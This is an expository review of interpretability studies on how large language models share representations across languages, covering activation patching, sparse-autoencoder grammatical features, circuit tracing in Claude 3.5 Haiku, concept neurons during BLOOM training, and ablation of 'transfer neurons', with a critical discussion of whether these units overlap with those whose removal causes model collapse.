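Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching, which means copying part of a model's internal state from one run into another. They gave LLaMA-2-7B pairs of prompts, each with five examples of single-word translations and a sixth word to translate. For instance, one prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the other asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of the book prompt after a given layer. They wrote it over the last token of the lemon prompt after the same layer and let the model continue. Across 200 such pairs, the most likely answer depended on the layer:

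| Layer where they copied the vector | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Up to layer 11, the copied vector has no effect on the answer, because later layers can still get the task and the word from the lemon prompt through attention. From layer 12, the vector contains the output language but not yet the word, so the model takes "lemon" from the prompt and answers in Italian. Neither prompt asks for the Italian word for lemon, so the model must be able to combine a language from one prompt with a meaning from another.

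This leaves open how the model represents the meaning. It could have one code for "book" that serves all languages. Or it could have a German code for "Buch" and a separate procedure for translating German into each other language. To decide between these, Dumas and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer onward. They also averaged it over five prompts that had the same concept but different languages. If the vector for concept $C$ in language $\ell_i$ is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average is

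$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

and the concept part survives intact. If each language has its own code, the average should be a muddle that no translation procedure can use.

With the averaged vector, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" an even higher probability than with a vector from a single prompt. Averaging over prompts that all used the same pair of languages did not produce this gain. The gain also appeared in five other models, including Llama-2-70B and Qwen1.5-7B.

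However, the translation test is flawed because Chinese was one of the five input languages, so a fifth of the average came from a prompt that contained the correct answer. In another experiment, Dumas and colleagues inserted averaged vectors into prompts for dictionary definitions. This avoided the problem for definitions in English and French, because the averages came only from other languages. LLaMA-2-7B's definitions were about as close to the reference definitions as those it wrote when the prompt contained the word itself, or slightly closer.

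This is strong evidence that the model represents the meaning of a word in a form that several languages can use. The concepts were simple (the definitions cover 200 words for things that one can draw) and didn't include any like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. A more important limitation for the question of a shared core is that patching replaces all 4,096 coordinates of a vector at once, so it shows which layers contain the meaning but not which units carry it.

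### Grammatical features common to many languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for smaller parts with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of learned features, only a few of them active at a time:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its activation, $b$ is a fixed vector, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The researchers trained one autoencoder on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and another on the middle layer of Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. The training text was mostly English.

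For each language and each grammatical concept, such as plural number or past tense, they trained a probe to detect the concept from the middle layer's activations. They then kept the 32 features that they estimated had the most influence on the probe. The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across the lists. For two lists of 32, a 50% overlap would mean about 21 shared features. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

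The features are also fairly specific to their concepts. Feature lists for different concepts overlapped by only 13.9% on average, though the overlap was 40.6% for masculine gender and singular number, which many languages express with a single ending.

Brinkmann and colleagues then retested the probes after removing every feature that was on the lists of at least two languages. The probes' average performance on Llama-3-8B fell to 61%, which the paper describes as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so the probes rely mostly on a small group of widely shared features.

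The test is partly circular, because the researchers chose the features for their influence on the probes and then measured the damage with the same probes. Requiring features to be influential in many languages also favors the strongest ones. A probe is a simple classifier separate from the model, so its failure shows only that it can no longer detect the grammar from that layer. The model might still write grammatically. Brinkmann and colleagues themselves noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had no similar effect on the text the model wrote.

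Their translation experiment is more convincing because it measures the model's output. The model translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while the researchers fixed a single feature at a multiple of its highest observed activation. This often turned a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, or a singular into a plural, and rarely affected the other grammatical concepts. The same feature worked in several languages.

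For some concepts, one feature was often not enough. The researchers also had to choose the features by hand and adjust the strength for each concept and language, and some translations degenerated. Still, if a feature can make verbs plural in both German and French, the two languages share some grammatical processing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues at Brown University and elsewhere compared the circuits used for grammatical tasks in English and Chinese and also report evidence of shared circuitry.

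### One antonym in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced individual computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company released in October 2024. They built a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks out of 30 million features, each of which is rarely active and often has a recognizable meaning. One case study uses English, French and Chinese versions of a prompt that asks for the opposite of "small". For each version, they computed which features contributed to the answer, discarded the less important ones and grouped the rest by meaning.

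The three versions produce similar diagrams. Features for smallness and features for antonyms together activate features for largeness, while other features track the language of the prompt and determine which word the model outputs. The multilingual groups contain 27 features, and 20 of them were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 were important enough to remain in the diagrams for all three, so the languages overlap more in which features are active than in how the model uses them.

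The diagrams describe the substitute, so the researchers tested them by changing activations in Claude itself:

| Features they suppressed | Features they activated instead | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Synonym | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Smallness | Heat | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language of the prompt | Another language | The opposite of "small" in that other language |

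The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but led to correct answers in French and Chinese. General damage to a model would not make it produce a suitable French synonym. The activations were unnaturally strong, at six times their level on an ordinary synonym prompt. But the answer changed at about four times the ordinary level in all three languages, as one would expect if the languages share a mechanism.

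Lindsey and colleagues also measured how many features are active on both a paragraph and its translation. The overlap is larger in the middle layers than at either end of the model. It is also larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

The antonym study covers one task, and the researchers say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, although one of the key steps, from "antonym" to "large", works by changing them. English seems to be the default in this shared processing, since the features for largeness often connect more strongly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their French or Chinese equivalents.

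*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) applies the same kind of substitute to other models and reports similar results. Intervening on a small set of language features in the final layers could change the output language. But shared circuits don't guarantee equal performance. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues point out that a model can answer a multi-step factual question in English and fail on the same question in another language.

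### From separate to shared during training

Chen and colleagues found more sharing in newer models, but they compared finished models that differ in many ways. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) followed individual models during training. Riemenschneider and Frank mainly used BLOOM-560M, whose developers published intermediate versions, and checked the main results on a larger BLOOM model and a small model of their own. They expected a model to start with separate codes for "house", "casa" and "Haus" and merge them later, because its limited capacity favors compact solutions.

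After 1,000 training steps, a probe could accurately identify a text's language from the activations of any layer. After 400,000 steps, its accuracy in the first layer had fallen to 57%. Accuracy was higher in the next few layers, fell again toward the middle, and recovered in the last ones, where the model has to produce words in a particular language.

The researchers then looked for neurons that respond to one of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" or "joy". They collected English sentences with and without each concept, translated them by machine and scored every feed-forward neuron by how well its activation separates the two groups. The top 500 neurons for a concept became more similar across languages as training went on. By the end of training, any two languages shared about 83 of their top 500 neurons. BLOOM-560M has about 98,000 feed-forward neurons, so two random lists of 500 would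 share two or three. The overlap was largest in layers 10 to 17 of 24.

Riemenschneider and Frank tested what these neurons do by setting the 500 neurons for a concept to their typical activation on sentences containing it and letting the model write without a prompt. After 10,000 training steps, neurons found with Spanish sentences about earthquakes led mainly to Spanish text about earthquakes. After 400,000 steps, neurons found the same way led mostly to English text, still about earthquakes. By then, the neurons apparently represented the concept separately from the language of the sentences used to find them.

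English is also the most common language in BLOOM's training data, so the model may default to it when it has no other cue. The neurons found with Swahili sentences did not lead to Swahili text at any stage. The generated text is on topic but often clumsy, as expected from a model this small. Five sixths of the neurons on a typical list still differ between two languages. The experiment therefore shows a clear trend toward sharing, but the model still represents much of each concept separately in each language.

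### Removing transfer neurons

Unlike these experiments, *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue) sets neurons to zero, as the collapse studies do. It examines Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Aya Expanse 8B. In these models, a sentence and its translation have similar activations in the middle layers and less similar ones near the beginning and end. The researchers looked for the feed-forward neurons that cause this convergence and divergence.

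For each layer, they computed an average vector $C$ for the region toward which a neuron might move the residual stream. They then scored each neuron by how much closer its contribution brings the stream to $C$:

$$\mathrm{Score}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\cos(h_k + A_{i,k}v_i,\; C) - \cos(h_k,\; C)\right]$$

Here $h_k$ is the residual stream just before the feed-forward block at the last token of sentence $k$, and $A_{i,k}v_i$ is neuron $i$'s contribution. Inbound neurons (Type-1 in the paper) are in the first 20 layers and move the stream toward a region shared with English. Outbound neurons (Type-2) are in the last 12 layers and move it toward the region of a particular language.

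Tezuka and Inoue removed the top 1,000 neurons of either type, about 0.2% of the total, and had the models answer open-ended writing prompts in Japanese, Dutch, Korean and Italian. They compared 50 texts per language with those of the intact models:

| Model | Without 1,000 inbound neurons | Without 1,000 outbound neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Gibberish in all four languages | Often gibberish, sometimes coherent text in another language |
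| Mistral-7B | Less fluent and more repetitive, but not gibberish | Less fluent, occasionally coherent text in another language |
| Aya Expanse 8B | Mostly coherent, with less variety | Repetitive, sometimes in another language or a mixture of two |

The gibberish from Llama-3-8B is compatible with the hypothesis, because a model that can't bring a question into the shared region might be unable to answer it. But losing a constant that every input needs would also produce gibberish. Removing 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect on factual-question tests, but this doesn't help decide between these explanations.

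Coherent text in the wrong language is much more informative. If a model is given a question in Italian and produces a sensible answer in English, it must have processed the meaning of the Italian, found relevant content and produced grammatical sentences, so only the choice of language failed. General damage is unlikely to be so selective, whereas the hypothesis predicts this failure if the residual stream never moves from the shared region to the Italian one. The replacement language tends to be close to the original in the model's internal space. For example, Italian questions led to English answers, and Japanese questions led to Chinese ones.

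Activation measurements support this reading. In Mistral-7B, removing the Japanese outbound neurons lowered the cosine similarity between the new and original average final-layer vectors for Japanese sentences to 0.75. Removing the Dutch ones instead lowered it only to 0.98. In Llama-3-8B, the corresponding figures were 0.39 and 0.78.

The paper doesn't report how often the models switched languages. The researchers judged the texts themselves and relied on machine translation for Dutch, Korean and Italian. The result would be much stronger if fluent readers counted the switches.

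The results for inbound neurons fit the hypothesis less well. According to the paper, Dutch and Italian are already close to English in the early layers, so they should need inbound neurons less than Japanese and Korean do. But on factual questions that the intact Llama-3-8B could mostly answer, removing these neurons lowered the score from 0.64 to 0.15 in Italian and only to 0.58 in Korean, the opposite of what one would expect. This may be partly because the Korean questions that the model gets right have simpler answers, such as numbers.

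### Are these the units that cause collapse?

Dumas, Brinkmann, Lindsey, Riemenschneider and Tezuka, each with colleagues, give evidence of shared processing, but none of them checks whether it depends on the units whose removal causes collapse. Their methods suggest that the two sets of units may overlap only slightly.

When these studies select units, they choose ones that respond to differences in meaning, grammar or language. Riemenschneider and Frank's lists would therefore exclude a neuron with the same activation on every text, even if the model couldn't work without it. The methods that find critical neurons or the core linguistic region favor large effects, whether or not these depend on the content of the text.

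These experiments also intervene in different places from the ones that caused collapse. Dumas and colleagues replaced vectors at the word to be translated or at the end of the prompt, and Brinkmann and colleagues changed features only at the last token when they steered translations. Neither team changed the first token, where LLaMA-2-7B has its massive activations. Shared meaning is easiest to find in the middle layers, whereas massive activations arise early and most of Qin and colleagues' critical neurons are in the first and last layers.

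A model may process different languages with shared units that are not in the set whose removal causes collapse. Suppose that its middle layers represent meaning with shared units, and that these units work only if an early layer supplies a certain constant. Removing the constant would stop the shared processing in every language, although the constant has nothing to do with meaning. Evidence for shared concepts would then not be evidence that the collapse-causing set contains them.

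A removed set as large as the core region of LLaMA-2-7B probably includes some parameters that contribute to shared concepts or grammar, but those parameters aren't necessarily the ones that cause the collapse.

The inbound neurons come closest to a direct test, because researchers selected them for a shared function and then removed them. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons on all four languages' lists make up 30% of those on any list, or roughly 360 to 630 neurons. Removing any language's list also drastically affects the other languages. The average vector in layer 20 then has a similarity to the original of between −0.19 and 0.09, so it points in an almost unrelated direction.

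In Mistral-7B, however, removing inbound neurons leaves this similarity above 0.8, and in Aya Expanse 8B it stays close to 0.9 or higher. Neither model collapses, but all three should have if models in general needed their top inbound neurons to produce text.

Llama-3-8B's list may include something that the other two lists don't, such as a neuron that feeds one of the super weights without which this model collapses. Such a neuron isn't an obvious candidate, because the score uses only the last token of a sentence, and a neuron that creates massive activations at the first token would probably contribute little there. Mistral-7B also collapses without its one super weight, but its lists of inbound neurons almost certainly don't include the neuron that feeds this weight, because the model could still write without them. In Mistral-7B, then, removing a thousand neurons chosen for bringing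 languages together harms fluency less than removing a single weight outside the set.
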